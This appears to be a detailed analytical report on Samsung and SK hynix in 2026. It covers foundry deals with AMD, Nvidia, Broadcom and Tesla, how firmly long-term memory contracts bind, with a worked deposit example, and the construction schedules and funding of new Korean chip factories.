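Samsung's agreement with AMD also put memory ahead of chip manufacturing. The two companies signed a memorandum on 18 March 2026 at Pyeongtaek, Samsung's most advanced chip complex. They agreed to "align on primary HBM4 supply" for AMD's MI455X accelerator and to work together on DDR5 for its server processors, but only to discuss whether Samsung might manufacture future AMD products. AMD was already a large customer for Samsung's HBM3E, so the memory terms continued an existing business. The foundry discussions were new.

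In October Design & Reuse listed a report headlined "AMD CEO Visits Samsung for HBM, Samsung Wants Foundry Orders in Return". Samsung has also discussed both memory and chip manufacturing with Nvidia. According to Tech Times' *Samsung Pursues Nvidia HBM4E Supply and LP40 Foundry Work After Seoul Bilateral* (2026), Jun Young-hyun, the head of Samsung's chip division, met Nvidia's Jensen Huang in Seoul in June and discussed HBM4E, HBM5 and having Samsung make the LP40, a future chip for running AI models.

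Selling memory and chip manufacturing together is a sensible way for Samsung to use the HBM shortage. A chip designer that cannot get enough HBM has a reason to try a foundry it would otherwise ignore, and the foundry needs large, demanding customers to improve. But customers who come for the memory may give Samsung only their less important chips, and Broadcom's wireless products may be an example. They may also leave when memory is plentiful again, so Samsung has until then to show them that its foundry is worth using for its own sake.

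### The foundry compared with TSMC

Samsung's share of the foundry market has fallen to about 7%, The Next Web reports, while TSMC makes more than 90% of the most advanced chips. *三星晶圆代工拿下Anthropic自研AI芯片制造订单，采用2nm工艺* (钟, 2026), relaying Korean press reports, puts TSMC's share of the whole market at 73%. With about ten times Samsung's business, TSMC can spread the cost of each new process over many more chips and learn from many more designs.

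Yield is the other large difference, and it is harder to measure because foundries keep their figures secret. The Next Web reports that Samsung has struggled with yields on its 2-nanometre process but gives no number. Samsung's good yield on its 4-nanometre base die is encouraging but only indirectly relevant, because a large AI processor made on a newer process is harder to produce without defects.

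Samsung's most promising opening is TSMC's lack of spare capacity. 钟 reports that customers have booked TSMC's 2-nanometre capacity into 2028 or 2029. On 2 December, Lee (2026), in *TSMC's 2nm Bottleneck Opens Door for Samsung, but Yield Is Key*, reported that Amazon and Google were considering Samsung for that reason. Samsung expects to win more than twice as many 2-nanometre projects in 2026 as in 2025, and expects AI and other high-performance chips to bring in over half of its foundry revenue in 2027. Chen (2026), in *Samsung secures Faraday 2nm ASIC order, broadening AI and HPC footprint*, reports that one of the new projects, from the Taiwanese design company Faraday, extends the 2-nanometre process from phones to cloud AI.

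The number of projects is a poor guide to revenue, however, because a trial run counts the same as an order for millions of chips. Industry estimates of the foundry's medium- to long-term orders are more useful. In July, they suggested the total could approach 50 trillion won, or about $33 billion, according to Wang (2026), in *Samsung Foundry comeback builds as Meta, Anthropic weigh chip deals*. Tesla's $16.5 billion contract alone would be about half of that. The contract runs until 2033, according to Samsung's quarterly filing, cited by 박 (2026) in *삼성전자, 3분기 누적 매출 500조 돌파…반도체 매출 314% 급증*.

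Among the American companies linked with the foundry, only Tesla has a contract with a published value.

| Customer | Chips | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | AI6 processors | Contract worth $16.5 billion |
| Nvidia | Processors for running AI models | In production; talks in June about the LP40 |
| Broadcom | Wireless chips, possibly others | MOU |
| AMD | Not specified | MOU to discuss foundry work |
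| Anthropic | Accelerator designed by Broadcom | Reported, unconfirmed |
| Meta, Google, Amazon | Custom AI chips | Reportedly considering Samsung |

The foundry was already improving in October 2025, when Samsung reported record orders and much smaller losses, according to Financial News' *[Conference Call] Samsung Electronics* (2025). Samsung still does not publish the foundry's profit or loss, but 권 reports that Korean brokers estimate both the foundry and System LSI lost money in the third quarter of 2026.

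Samsung can afford to wait for its foundry to become profitable. The chip division earned 106.5 trillion won of the company's 107.4 trillion won operating profit that quarter, according to Xinhua's *Samsung Electronics posts record Q3 profit, revenue on surging chip demand* (2026). A foundry loss of 2 trillion won, an assumed figure, would have reduced the division's profit by less than 2%. If memory prices fell, the same loss would take a much larger share of profit, and Samsung might be less willing to wait.

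### Pyeongtaek and Taylor

Samsung would make Broadcom's 2-nanometre chips at Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul, according to The Next Web. Its other important 2-nanometre site is a new factory in Taylor, Texas. Samsung (2025) planned to start operations there in 2026 and will only just manage it. By late October the company had the first cleanroom running and was moving equipment in. Wang (2026) reported that trial runs may begin in mid-to-late December, with commercial production to follow in 2027.

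Taylor's main customer is Tesla, whose AI6 chips Samsung plans to make there under the $16.5 billion contract, according to Free Press Journal's *Samsung's Texas Chip Plant To Begin Trial Operations In December* (2026). In September, Wang reported in *Samsung's Taylor fab reportedly fully booked before 2nm production begins* (2026) that customers had booked all of the factory's capacity. That is a good sign of demand, but the factory's yield is unknown because it has not started production, and customers can move or reduce their bookings if the first chips disappoint.

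Samsung is preparing for a second factory at Taylor. In *Samsung steps up Taylor Fab 2 preparations as foundry capacity tightens*, Wang (2026) reported in August that Samsung had asked equipment suppliers to start on safety compliance, months before construction was due to begin. On its October results call, however, Samsung said only that it was considering additional factories, without giving a location or date.

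How much Korea gains also depends on where Samsung makes the chips. Chips made in Pyeongtaek are Korean exports and support Korean jobs and suppliers. Chips made in Taylor, Texas, also earn money for Samsung, and American customers may prefer them because they are made in the United States, but production there adds less to Korea's manufacturing base.

### Broadcom's orders since July

No firm Broadcom order had become public by early December. On 20 October, Liang (2026) still called Broadcom's 2-nanometre orders "potential" in *Samsung's US 2nm ramp faces no room for error*, and argued that Samsung's chances of turning customer interest into a wider recovery depended on yields and steady output at Taylor. This focus on Taylor is somewhat at odds with The Next Web's report that Broadcom's chips would come from Pyeongtaek. Broadcom may be waiting to see how the process performs overall before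 it commits to either site.

박's account of Samsung's filing of 16 November mentions the Tesla contract but no order from Broadcom. Samsung's overseas subsidiaries have multi-year memory contracts with several global customers that the account does not name, and Broadcom could be one of them. Broadcom was not among Samsung's five largest customers in the first nine months of the year. Those were Alphabet (Google's parent company), Amazon, Apple and two electronics distributors.

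If the Anthropic chip goes ahead, it would be the first Broadcom-designed AI processor Samsung is known to have made. At the prices assumed earlier, the processors and memory for 200,000 accelerators would cost about $670 million, roughly one three-hundredth of the memorandum's $200 billion. Memory would make up about 86% of the $670 million. Samsung could therefore reach most of the memorandum's value by selling HBM to Broadcom, even if TSMC kept making nearly all of Broadcom's AI processors.

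## How long-term memory contracts work and how firmly they bind

Long-term agreements (LTAs) oblige customers to buy memory, at least on paper, whereas Nvidia's letter of intent and Broadcom's memorandum do not. By late October 2026, SK hynix had signed LTAs with 14 customers and Samsung with 10. Both chipmakers expect the agreements to steady their profits when memory prices next fall, but the longer contracts that memory makers had before the last crash gave them little protection.

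### The crash of 2022–23

Memory makers have traditionally sold under contracts of a year or less and renegotiated prices every few months. In fiscal 2025, Micron still described "substantially all" of its customer contracts as short-term, according to edgar.tools' *Revenue and Customer Contract Liabilities*.

Short contracts suit a product that buyers can get from several makers, but they leave the makers exposed to falling prices. When prices rise, the makers all order equipment and build factories. The new capacity arrives two or three years later, sometimes just as demand weakens, and prices then collapse. SK hynix describes this pattern in its prospectus and adds that many of its costs don't fall when its sales do.

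The last memory crash began in the third quarter of 2022, after 18 months of strong demand. In 2023 SK hynix lost 9.1 trillion won on revenue of 32.8 trillion. Micron's annual revenue fell from $30.7 billion to $15.5 billion, and its chips cost 9.1% more to make than they sold for. Micron lost $5.8 billion even though it had cut investment by 36%, according to 虎嗅网's *内存厂还会有周期吗？* (2026). Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, later recalled that large customers with full warehouses had forced the price of an 8 GB DRAM chip down from about $30 to about $10.

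The longer contracts of the time did not prevent this. Mehrotra said in August 2026 that "long-term agreement" had been a misnomer, because the contracts lasted 12 months and could not force anyone to buy. *마이크론 회장이 밝힌 '메모리 장기공급계약'의 비밀* (박, 2026) reports that he called them handshake deals. Mehrotra was promoting Micron's new contracts and had reason to criticize the old ones, but other accounts agree with him. 华尔街见闻's *详解存储长协* (2026) reports that buyers could reduce, postpone or abandon their purchases at little cost, and that long-term contracts covered only 20–30% of the industry's business from 2023 to 2025.

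### The terms of the new contracts

Neither Samsung nor SK hynix has published an LTA. The known terms come from their results calls, from brokers and from the press.

Samsung and SK hynix normally sign five-year memory contracts. Each year, Samsung and its customer can agree to extend the contract by a year, for example from 2030 to 2031, as 박 (2026) explains in *삼성·SK·마이크론의 '메모리 5년 계약' 시대의 다른 셈 법*. SK hynix is discussing extensions with some customers. If a Samsung customer expects a glut, it can refuse to extend, and the remaining term then falls from five years to four. The refusal would give Samsung an early warning of weaker demand but no extra sales.

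The customer promises to buy a certain quantity, and the maker plans its production and investment around that promise. The two Korean companies have not disclosed the quantities, or what a customer owes if it takes less. Micron has been more open about its contracts. They are "take-or-pay", so the customer pays for the promised quantity whether or not it takes delivery, and Mehrotra said they contain no exit clause. In the spring, Samsung called its new agreements "binding" without explaining how, according to *SK hynix flooded with unprecedented offers from big tech firms* (2026), a Reuters story in The Korea Times.

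박 reports that makers and customers renegotiate the price every year or half-year within agreed limits, rather than fixing it for five years. SK hynix said in October that its prices follow the market within a range that depends on the customer and the product (권 (2026), in *SK하이닉스 "14곳과 장기공급계약…5년 넘는 계약도 요청*). Samsung has set a minimum price for its mainstream products. Bank of America analysts cited by 华尔街见闻 found that Samsung's contract prices can fall by no more than 5% a quarter but can rise without limit.

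Reports conflict on whether SK hynix's contracts have a price cap. 华尔街见闻 cites Korean media reports, relayed by TrendForce, that SK hynix had removed the cap from its latest contracts. But the "range" that SK hynix described in October suggests an upper limit. Both could be true, because the terms vary by customer.

Buyers also put down money. Samsung's contracts include large prepayments spread over the whole term, and by the end of July the company had received about a quarter of the agreed total, according to 董 (2026), in *三星电话会*. SK hynix takes deposits, which it says should keep the contracts in force even in a downturn, as 이 (2026) reports in *[해설]SK하이닉스 "빅테크 메모리 수요 견조"…10개사와 LTA 계약*. Neither company has disclosed the amounts. In May, Reuters reported that memory makers and their customers had discussed prepayments of 30–40%.

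Some customers went beyond deposits and offered to pay for whole production lines at SK hynix, or for lithography machines that cost hundreds of millions of dollars each. SK hynix had plenty of cash and was wary, two people told Reuters, because such deals could tie it to particular buyers and require it to charge them less.

| | SK hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 14 customers (October) | 10 customers (October) | 16 agreements (June) |
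| Usual term | Five years | Five years, extendable each year | Five years; three for carmakers |
| Price | Follows the market within an agreed range | Minimum for mainstream products | Mostly a minimum and a maximum |
| Money from buyers | Deposits, amount secret | Prepayments, amount secret | $22 billion, mostly cash |
| Must buyers pay for memory they do not take? | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Yes |

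Micron has disclosed more about its contracts than Samsung or SK hynix. S&P Global (2026) reports that Micron's agreements guarantee it at least $100 billion in legally enforceable revenue, backed by about $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay. Fortune contrasted these contracts with "soft letters of intent" and noted that customers who walk away lose their money. Samsung and SK hynix have not published a minimum revenue figure, though their terms may be just as strict.

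### A worked example

In an invented example, a cloud company agrees to buy 100 million gigabytes of DRAM a year for five years. The market price at signing is $10 a gigabyte. The contract price follows the market but cannot go below $7 or above $14. The buyer pays a deposit of $300 million, which the memory maker counts towards the last purchases, or keeps if the buyer leaves early.

| Market price per GB | Contract price per GB | Buyer pays in a year | Cost of the same memory on the market | Result for the buyer |
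|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $14 | $1,400 million | $2,000 million | Saves $600 million |
| $10 | $10 | $1,000 million | $1,000 million | No difference |
| $5 | $7 | $700 million | $500 million | Overpays by $200 million |
| $3 | $7 | $700 million | $300 million | Overpays by $400 million |

If the market price doubles, the maker earns $400 million more than at signing but $600 million less than it could get elsewhere. This gives the maker a reason to break the contract, and the buyer's deposit does not deter it. Samsung and SK hynix have not disclosed any penalty for late or incomplete deliveries, though their customers may well have insisted on one.

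If the price halves, the maker's revenue drops by $300 million instead of $500 million. The buyer overpays by $200 million a year and may consider leaving. With one year left, leaving would cost it the $300 million deposit, so it stays. At a market price of $4, the overpayment would equal the deposit. At $3, the buyer would save $100 million by leaving.

The deposit binds the buyer much less early in the contract. With five years left and a market price that looks likely to stay at $5, the buyer would overpay by $1 billion, so giving up the deposit would save it $700 million. Leaving costs less than staying once the market price drops below $6.40. Extending the contract every year makes this worse, because about five years always remain. Samsung also collects its prepayments gradually, so a customer that leaves early may lose little unless it still owes the rest.

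How firmly a contract binds the buyer depends mainly on the deposit as a share of the remaining purchases at the minimum price. In the example, the $300 million deposit is about 9% of the $3.5 billion in remaining purchases, so the buyer gains by leaving once the market price is more than 9% below the minimum. Micron holds cash and letters of credit worth about 22% of its guaranteed revenue. The same share in the example would lower the five-year threshold from $6.40 to $5.46. A take-or-pay clause binds the buyer more firmly, because a buyer that left would still owe the $700 million a year. The buyer would then never gain by leaving, provided the maker was willing to sue and the buyer had the money.

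Stricter price protection also gives the buyer more reason to leave. Suppose the contract had no $7 minimum but limited price falls to 5% a quarter, as Samsung's contracts reportedly do. If the market price immediately dropped to $5, the contract price would take 14 quarters to fall that far. In the first year, the buyer would overpay by about $381 million, compared with $200 million under the $7 minimum.

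A crash on the scale Mehrotra described, from $30 to $10, would cut the example's market price to about $3.33. The buyer would then gain by leaving the contract even in its final year. A real buyer would hesitate, because it would need the same three makers for its next generation of HBM. It would more likely ask for a lower price in return for a longer contract, and a maker with few other large customers would probably agree. The contract would survive, but it would give the maker less protection than expected.

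### How much output the contracts cover

SK hynix said on its July results call that it had finished negotiating long-term agreements (LTAs) with about ten customers, but declined to give their share of its sales. In October it said LTAs covered over 50% of its total capacity for 2027 and 2028, and that it planned to keep the share at about that level.

SK hynix also said in October that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029. According to 董, that statement combines the quantities in signed LTAs with demand still under negotiation. SK hynix considered those negotiations very likely to succeed because they were based on customers' specific purchase plans. If signed contracts cover 55% of capacity in 2028, for example, the other 45% depends on deals not yet signed. SK hynix has not published a signed share for 2029. "Sold out" therefore means the company expects to find a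 buyer for everything it makes, but customers could still change their minds about much of it.

Samsung's most quoted figure, 60–70% of its capacity assigned to LTAs, is a target. Samsung gave no year for it on its July call, but 권's report of the October call ties it to capacity in 2030. The target is not directly comparable with SK hynix's figure, which covers signed contracts for 2027 and 2028. In July, Samsung had signed with five large data-centre customers and was close to agreement with five more, as Wang (2026) reported in *Samsung signs five-year memory deals as chip shortage stretches to 2028*. By October it had 10 customers under contract and was negotiating with another 10.

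Outside estimates are often higher than the companies' own. In September, *Memory LTAs lock up 50-70% of capacity* (Han, 2026) cited supply-chain sources who said that the two Korean makers had reserved about 70% of their capacity for LTAs and that Micron had locked in about 60%. In June, Micron had said that its signed agreements covered roughly 20% of its DRAM volume and a third of its flash (Platform Aeronaut, *MU 3Q26 transcript*). Micron may have signed more over the summer, but the sources probably also counted capacity set aside for contracts still under negotiation.

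The contracts are spreading beyond AI companies. 김 (2026), in *삼성 "메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상*, reports that makers of phones, car electronics and network equipment now want them from Samsung too. In November, Apple signed an LTA for Samsung's DRAM that includes a minimum price (신 (2026), in *애플도 '메모리 줄서기'…삼성·SK, 공급자 우위 굳힌다*). According to 虎嗅网, Apple was among the customers that bought DRAM for about $10 a chip in the last crash. The shortage had evidently reduced Apple's bargaining power a great deal, but buyers may still resist paying the minimum price in a glut.

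### Whether the July agreements became LTAs

No company has announced that a July letter or memorandum has become an LTA. Samsung and SK hynix do not name their LTA customers, so the evidence is indirect.

Nvidia may already have had a supply contract with SK hynix before the summit. 박 (2026), in *엔비디아-SK, 2년 LTA 공식화…이젠 삼성전자 차례*, reported on 8 June that the two companies had signed a two-year LTA for memory. The next day, in *"돈으로도 못 구한다"…AI가 바꾼 메모리 산업*, the same reporter gave the term as two years or more. The companies' announcement of their June partnership gave no supply terms. If the Korean reports are right, Nvidia had a fairly short contract in June, and the July letter of intent set out what the two sides hoped to do over a longer period.

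SK hynix also seemed to treat its LTAs and its cooperation with Nvidia as separate. On its results call five days after the summit, it described its LTAs and then mentioned its long-term cooperation with Nvidia as another support for its profits, according to 권 (2026), *SK하이닉스 "LTA 통상 5년…예치금도 포함해 투자 안정성 확보"*. However, one remark on a call is weak evidence.

Other customers could have moved from a July agreement to an LTA since then. SK hynix had about ten LTA customers in July and 14 in October. The new ones might include Microsoft or Anthropic, which 이데일리's *SK, 엔비디아 등과 1100조원 AI 메모리·팩토리 동맹* (2026) lists among SK Group's partners for the $250 billion outside the Nvidia deal.

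People in the industry believe Samsung's first five LTA customers were Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Google, Meta and Oracle. They think the next group may include OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Broadcom, 박 reported in August. If they are right about Broadcom, the memory part of its $200 billion memorandum could have become an LTA by October, when Samsung's total reached 10.

The July sums overlap with the LTAs, whichever customers have signed. SK hynix's "sold out" statement covers all its DRAM and HBM through 2029, so it already includes any memory that Nvidia or Microsoft plans to buy from it in those years, whether the quantities are signed or still under negotiation. Adding SK Group's $750 billion to the value of the LTAs would count many of the same chips twice.

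第一财经's *壹评级* (2026), a Chinese market commentary, treated the July deals as firm purchase contracts and concluded that memory profits would stay on a high "plateau" instead of collapsing after a peak. The LTAs may justify some of that optimism, but letters of intent with no published quantities or prices do not.

### Whether the boom-and-bust cycle is over

SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-jung, told investors in October that the change in the company's business mattered more than its record profits, because customers' trust was turning into long-term contracts. Bank of America called the contracts a key reason memory prices should become less volatile, 박 reports. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter*, agreed that the familiar pattern was giving way "for now" to something closer to a contracted business.

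虎嗅网 tested whether long-term contracts would have protected memory makers in the crashes of 2009, 2016 and 2023. It found that contracts protecting half of Micron's revenue would have kept its gross margin and cash flow positive in 2023, and concluded that makers need contracts covering 40–50% of their sales to survive a crash of that size. SK hynix's contracts already cover more than that share of its sales for 2027 and 2028.

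A rough calculation supports the result for 2023. Micron would have needed 18% more for half of its sales to cover its production costs, and about 75% more for that half to avoid a loss. In Mehrotra's example, where the price fell to $10, a minimum of $18 would have been enough to avoid a loss. Today's minimum prices may be higher relative to costs. Micron says that even at its minimum prices, its gross margin would be well above its previous peak, which 华尔街见闻 puts at just over 60%.

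But the test assumes that customers would have paid, and it leaves out the contracts' effect on the rest of the market. In a glut, customers with LTAs have to take more memory than they need, so they buy nothing extra elsewhere. The makers would then have fewer buyers for their uncommitted output, which is up to half of the total at SK hynix, and its price could fall further than in 2023.

Morningstar's *Forget SpaceX—SK Hynix's record US IPO tests the AI trade's hottest corner* quotes its analyst Yu, who thinks new factories will probably erode memory makers' power to set prices and could start another downturn. SK hynix's first factory at Yongin alone should raise its capacity by roughly 60% by 2030, and Samsung, Micron and Chinese companies are expanding too. SK hynix, however, expects the shortage to last until 2030, partly because HBM takes much more work to produce than ordinary DRAM.

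Demand could also fall. Fortune reported in July that large buyers such as Alphabet and Microsoft increasingly borrow or sell shares to pay for data centres they used to fund from their own cash, and one investment manager warned of a possible "speculative bubble". Contracts protect SK hynix less well against a broad fall in demand than against one customer cancelling, because it can then keep the deposit and sell the memory to another. If investors stopped funding AI, many of its 14 customers might want to renegotiate at the same time, and suing them all would probably lose SK hynix their future orders.

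Large swings in share prices suggest that investors had not settled on how much the contracts were worth, although share prices react to many things at once. By 29 July, Samsung's shares had fallen almost 40% from their June peak and SK hynix's almost half, according to 虎嗅网. SK hynix's shares fell 9.6% on 29 July, the day it reported record profits and revealed its LTAs with about ten customers. They rose 10.9% on the day in October when it announced that it had 14.

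The contracts will probably make the next downturn milder for Samsung and SK hynix, because even a renegotiated long-term agreement should bring in more than the handshake deals of 2022. They are unlikely to prevent a downturn, because prices still move with the market, much of the output has no signed buyer, and the deposits might be too small to keep customers from backing out in a crash like the last one. If SK hynix is right about the shortage, most of the five-year contracts will not be seriously tested until shortly before they expire. Samsung could find out sooner whether its contracts hold, since its customers decide each year whether to add another year.

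## Whether the new factories can supply what was promised

The agreements announced in July run for about five years, so a factory can help fulfil them only if it is producing chips well before 2031. Samsung's construction plans extend to 2040. Most of the new DRAM factory space before 2030 will probably come from SK hynix's M15X factory in Cheongju, its first factory in Yongin, and Samsung's fifth factory in Pyeongtaek.

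### From decision to output

A memory factory first needs land, permits, a grid connection and a water supply. On a new site, securing these can take longer than the construction itself. *Blue House Drives Home the Hornam Semiconductor Cluster* (Song and Hwang, 2026) includes a remark that building the core infrastructure alone took eight years, apparently at Yongin.

The company then puts up the building and fits out the cleanroom, where filtered air keeps dust off the wafers. Contracts for Samsung's fifth Pyeongtaek factory, P5, show the order of the work. *삼성전자 평택 P5 '속도전'…건설 넘어 생산설비 발주 시동* (박, 2026) reports that suppliers won contracts for cleanroom products in July 2026, piping in September and electrical work in October. In early December the supplier STI won a contract worth 96 billion won, probably for the system that feeds chemicals to the production machines, which come next.

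Once the machines are in place, engineers run trial wafers and adjust the process until enough of the chips work. HBM also needs stacking, packaging and each customer's approval. Output therefore starts well after a cleanroom opens. SK hynix plans to open its first Yongin cleanroom in February 2027 and ship the first production wafers in the fourth quarter, eight to ten months later, according to 전자신문's *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다* (2026).

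Samsung told investors in July that it expected no significant increase in supply before 2028 because a new factory takes more than three years to start producing, according to 董. The Yongin schedule fits that lead time, since SK hynix announced the first investment there in July 2024, more than three years before the first wafers are due.

SK hynix has built M15X faster. It planned to start construction in April 2024 and opened the cleanroom in October 2025, ahead of schedule (Star News Korea, 2026). It expects the factory to reach full capacity by the end of 2026, about two years and eight months after construction was due to start. But M15X is in Cheongju, where SK hynix already had factories, so the company did not have to develop a new site from scratch.

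A chip factory's machines cost much more than its building. SK hynix budgeted 5.3 trillion won for the M15X building and more than 20 trillion for the whole project. The two companies can therefore put up buildings early and decide later how fast to fill them. SK hynix's chief financial officer, Kim Woo-hyun, said in October that the company would bring construction forward but open cleanrooms in stages and adjust machine deliveries to demand (Financial News' *[IR] SK하닉 "신규 팹 건설 일정 앞당겨…클린룸, 단계별 오픈* (2026)). Samsung described much the same policy that month. Building early saves a year or two if demand stays strong and leaves most of the money unspent if it weakens.

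### The June 2026 projects

President Lee's three mega-projects, announced on 29 June, cover chips, AI data centres and "physical AI", meaning robots and other machines that AI controls. Samsung and SK Group are the main investors. Reported costs differ widely. The Korea Times put the cost at over 4,000 trillion won. *'샌프란 AI 선언' 이 대통령 "韓, 대체 불가 AI 공급망 핵심국가로 도약* (송, 2026) reports that Lee gave a figure of 4,700 trillion won in San Francisco. Reuters' *South Korea unveils US$576 billion megaprojects to dominate AI, chip market* (2026) has a much lower figure in its headline, and three days later Reuters' *SK Hynix to spend $64 billion on memory chip plants* (2026) mentioned a $2.1 trillion plan. The presidential office's English account, by Theresia, gives 1,558 trillion won.

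These totals mostly describe different parts of the same plans.

| Reported total | What it covers | Period |
|---|---|---|
| 4,700 trillion won | All the plans of Samsung (2,655 trillion) and SK Group (2,100 trillion), including data centres | To 2040 for Samsung Electronics; no single end date for SK |
| Over 4,000 trillion won | Probably the same plans, rounded down | Not stated |
| $2.1 trillion | Probably chips only: Samsung Electronics (2,100 trillion won) and SK hynix (1,100 trillion) | As above |
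| 1,558 trillion won | Chips, robots and data centres in three regions outside the capital area | Not stated |
| More than $576 billion (about 889 trillion won) | Mainly the new memory factories in the southwest (800 trillion) | "Several years" |

Financial News' *A staggering 4,700 trillion won* (2026) breaks down the largest figure. Its total for Samsung is about 200 trillion won higher than the 2,450 trillion in Samsung's regulatory filing, *Future BusinessㆍManagement Plan* (2026), probably because it includes affiliates such as the parts maker Samsung Electro-Mechanics. SK Group's 2,100 trillion won consists of 1,100 trillion for SK hynix's factories and about 1,000 trillion for SK Telecom's data centres.

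*South Korea to pour 1,500 trillion won into non-capital regions* (Bae, 2026) gives a figure of 881 trillion won for new chip plants outside the capital region, which is close to the $576 billion. Of this, 800 trillion won is for four memory factories in the southwest and 81 trillion is for HBM plants in the central Chungcheong region.

Nearly all of this money comes from companies. Bae reports that the government plans to spend slightly more than 30 trillion won over 15 years on newer products such as next-generation memory, or about 2 trillion a year. Samsung alone is investing 38 times that annual amount in chips in 2026. Power lines and water supply may add to the public cost. Bae also says the government is investing 550 trillion won in data centres in partnership with SK and others, but Theresia attributes that investment to the companies. Some of it may come from foreign technology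 companies and other outside investors, which SK Telecom is considering bringing in, according to a Reuters summary of the plans.

The plans are also much less firm than they appear from the totals. Samsung's filing lists no board decision and describes the programme as a guideline that may change. SK hynix will invest in stages, according to demand and its long-term customer contracts, and expects to fund the investment from its own cash flow (Song (2026), in *SK hynix to Invest 1,100 Trillion Won*).

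By August, SK hynix had announced specific budgets for its first two Yongin factories, a flash-memory factory and a packaging plant. These budgets total about 104 trillion won, less than a tenth of the 1,100 trillion.

Some of the programme also predates its name. According to Asia Business Daily's *Where Will Samsung's 500 Trillion and SK's 122 Trillion Complex Investments*, Samsung and SK hynix already planned in January 2024, under President Yoon, to invest 622 trillion won in chip sites south of Seoul by 2047. SK hynix's share was 122 trillion won, and its budget for Yongin alone has since grown to 600 trillion.

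### What the companies are spending now

Samsung plans capital spending of 84.4 trillion won in 2026, including 76.8 trillion for chips, 권 reports. Its long-term plan to spend 2,100 trillion won on chips over 15 years averages 140 trillion a year, nearly twice what it plans to spend on chips in 2026.

In July, SK hynix raised its planned spending for 2026 to between 45 and 50 trillion won, and it expects to spend considerably more in 2027, according to *SK Hynix postQ* (Ansari and Kyal, 2026).

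Money does not currently limit construction. Samsung's chip division earned more in the third quarter than it will invest all year. SK hynix plans to return about 100 trillion won to shareholders for 2026, roughly twice its capital spending, 董 reports. A fall in memory prices would change this, because both companies depend on current profits to pay for factories that will take a decade or more to build.

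### The sites

| Site | Product | Next steps |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix M15X, Cheongju | DRAM, including HBM4 | Full capacity by end of 2026 |
| SK hynix Y1, Yongin | DRAM, including HBM | First cleanroom February 2027; first production wafers in fourth quarter |
| SK hynix Y2, Yongin | DRAM, including HBM | Construction from July 2027; first cleanroom June 2029 |
| SK hynix P&T7, Cheongju | HBM packaging | Completion by end of 2027 |
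| SK hynix M17, Cheongju | Flash | First cleanroom December 2028 |
| Samsung P5, Pyeongtaek | Memory | Main machines perhaps from May or June 2027 |
| Samsung Line 5, Onyang | HBM packaging | Operation from June 2028 |
| Samsung, Yongin | Originally processors and other logic chips | Construction from 2028 under the January 2024 plan |
| Both companies, southwest | Memory (four factories) | No published construction date |

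M15X is the only one of these factories that will add much memory before late 2027. SK hynix expects its DRAM shipments to grow by about 25% in the fourth quarter of 2026, partly because M15X is making more HBM4 and partly because the company is moving other production to a newer process.

Y1 is far larger, equivalent to six M15X production lines according to Asia Business Daily's *Yongin Cluster Investment to Expand to 600 Trillion Won*. Han (2026) reports in *SK Hynix races to open Yongin triple-deck fab in 2027* that it has three stacked production floors. By early November, builders had finished the first section's frame and about 86% of the overall work on that section, according to 전자신문. The second section is due for completion in June 2028, so Y1 will reach its full size well after it produces its first wafers.

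SK hynix now wants to complete its fourth Yongin factory by 2033 instead of 2045. But 권 (2026), reporting from the site in November, explains that this target covers only the factory's first cleanroom. The other cleanrooms and the machines will follow as demand requires. Y2 will also be fitted out in stages as demand requires, with investment due to continue until October 2031 (Song, 2026, *SK hynix to Invest 54 Trillion Won in Yongin and Cheongju*). If Y2 takes as long as Y1 to go from cleanroom to production, it will produce its first wafers in early 2030, near the end of the July agreements.

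In July, Samsung was about to order more than 10 trillion won of machines for P5 at Pyeongtaek, according to *삼성 평택 5공장, 10조+α 반도체 장비 발주 임박* (권, 2026). In December, however, 박 expected the main orders to start only in April or May 2027. Samsung had discussed moving the first deliveries up from July or August to May or June, which would leave almost no time between order and delivery, so it has presumably already reserved machines with their makers. If P5 then takes as long as Y1 to start production, it will do so in early 2028. Samsung is also building P5-2 from the same design to save time.

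Samsung's Yongin site is separate from SK hynix's and much further behind. In 2023 Samsung planned to build six factories there by 2042 for 360 trillion won. If construction starts in 2028 and production begins three years later, the first output would come in 2031. Samsung's other large project, the foundry in Taylor, Texas, makes processors, so it does not relieve the memory shortage.

The four southwestern factories are the most politically prominent and have the least certain schedule. Caixin Global's *South Korea Bets on Chips and AI in Sweeping Industrial Push* (2026) reports that the government wants them finished before Lee's term ends in June 2030. In June, Samsung called the city of Gwangju a candidate site, and SK hynix had not chosen a location. Song and Hwang report that the new region is meant for demand that arises after Yongin. Two or three buildings might be standing by 2030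 if work started very soon, but large-scale production by then seems unlikely. The July agreements will probably have expired before these factories produce much.

### What holds construction back

Power and water are the most serious constraint on the later sites. The day after the June announcement, Kim Rok-ho, an analyst at Hana Securities, named power, water and permits as the main conditions for carrying out the plans (Park (2026), in *Samsung and SK's Semiconductor Investment Roadmap*). SK hynix's nearer projects are in a better position because the first stage of power and water supply for Y2 is 99% complete and M17 can use Cheongju's existing supply. Samsung, however, did not award a 111 billion won contract for a tunnel to carry power cables to P5 until December 2026.

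The southwest would need new power supplies and the lines to carry them. The government intends to rely heavily on renewable and nuclear power there. Chip factories run day and night, so solar and wind power would need backup from storage or other power stations. The data centres planned for the same region will also need electricity.

Chipmaking machines are in demand because Samsung, SK hynix and their competitors are all equipping factories at the same time. 박 reports that SK hynix began ordering the main machines for Y1 in October and expects deliveries from the first quarter of 2027. Builders are also in demand. Samsung C&T, the affiliate that builds Samsung's chip factories, used to build Samsung's offices too, but now leaves ordinary buildings to other contractors so it can concentrate on the factories.

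Skilled workers may be harder to find in the southwest than near Seoul, where most of the industry is. Samsung said it was considering Gwangju partly because it expected the state to help with training and living conditions, as well as electricity and water. The company evidently does not think land and power alone will attract enough engineers.

The choice of region is disputed. The southwest lacks major industrial hubs, according to AP's *South Korean tech giants will invest $518 billion in chip plants* (2026), and it is a traditional stronghold of Lee's party. Some people suspected the government had pressed the companies to build there. A business source told Financial News that the decision was purely economic and that no government could force an investment of this size. But a company that depends on the state for permits and power has reason not to say it was pressured. Companies can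 also agree to a plan in June and postpone the spending for years.

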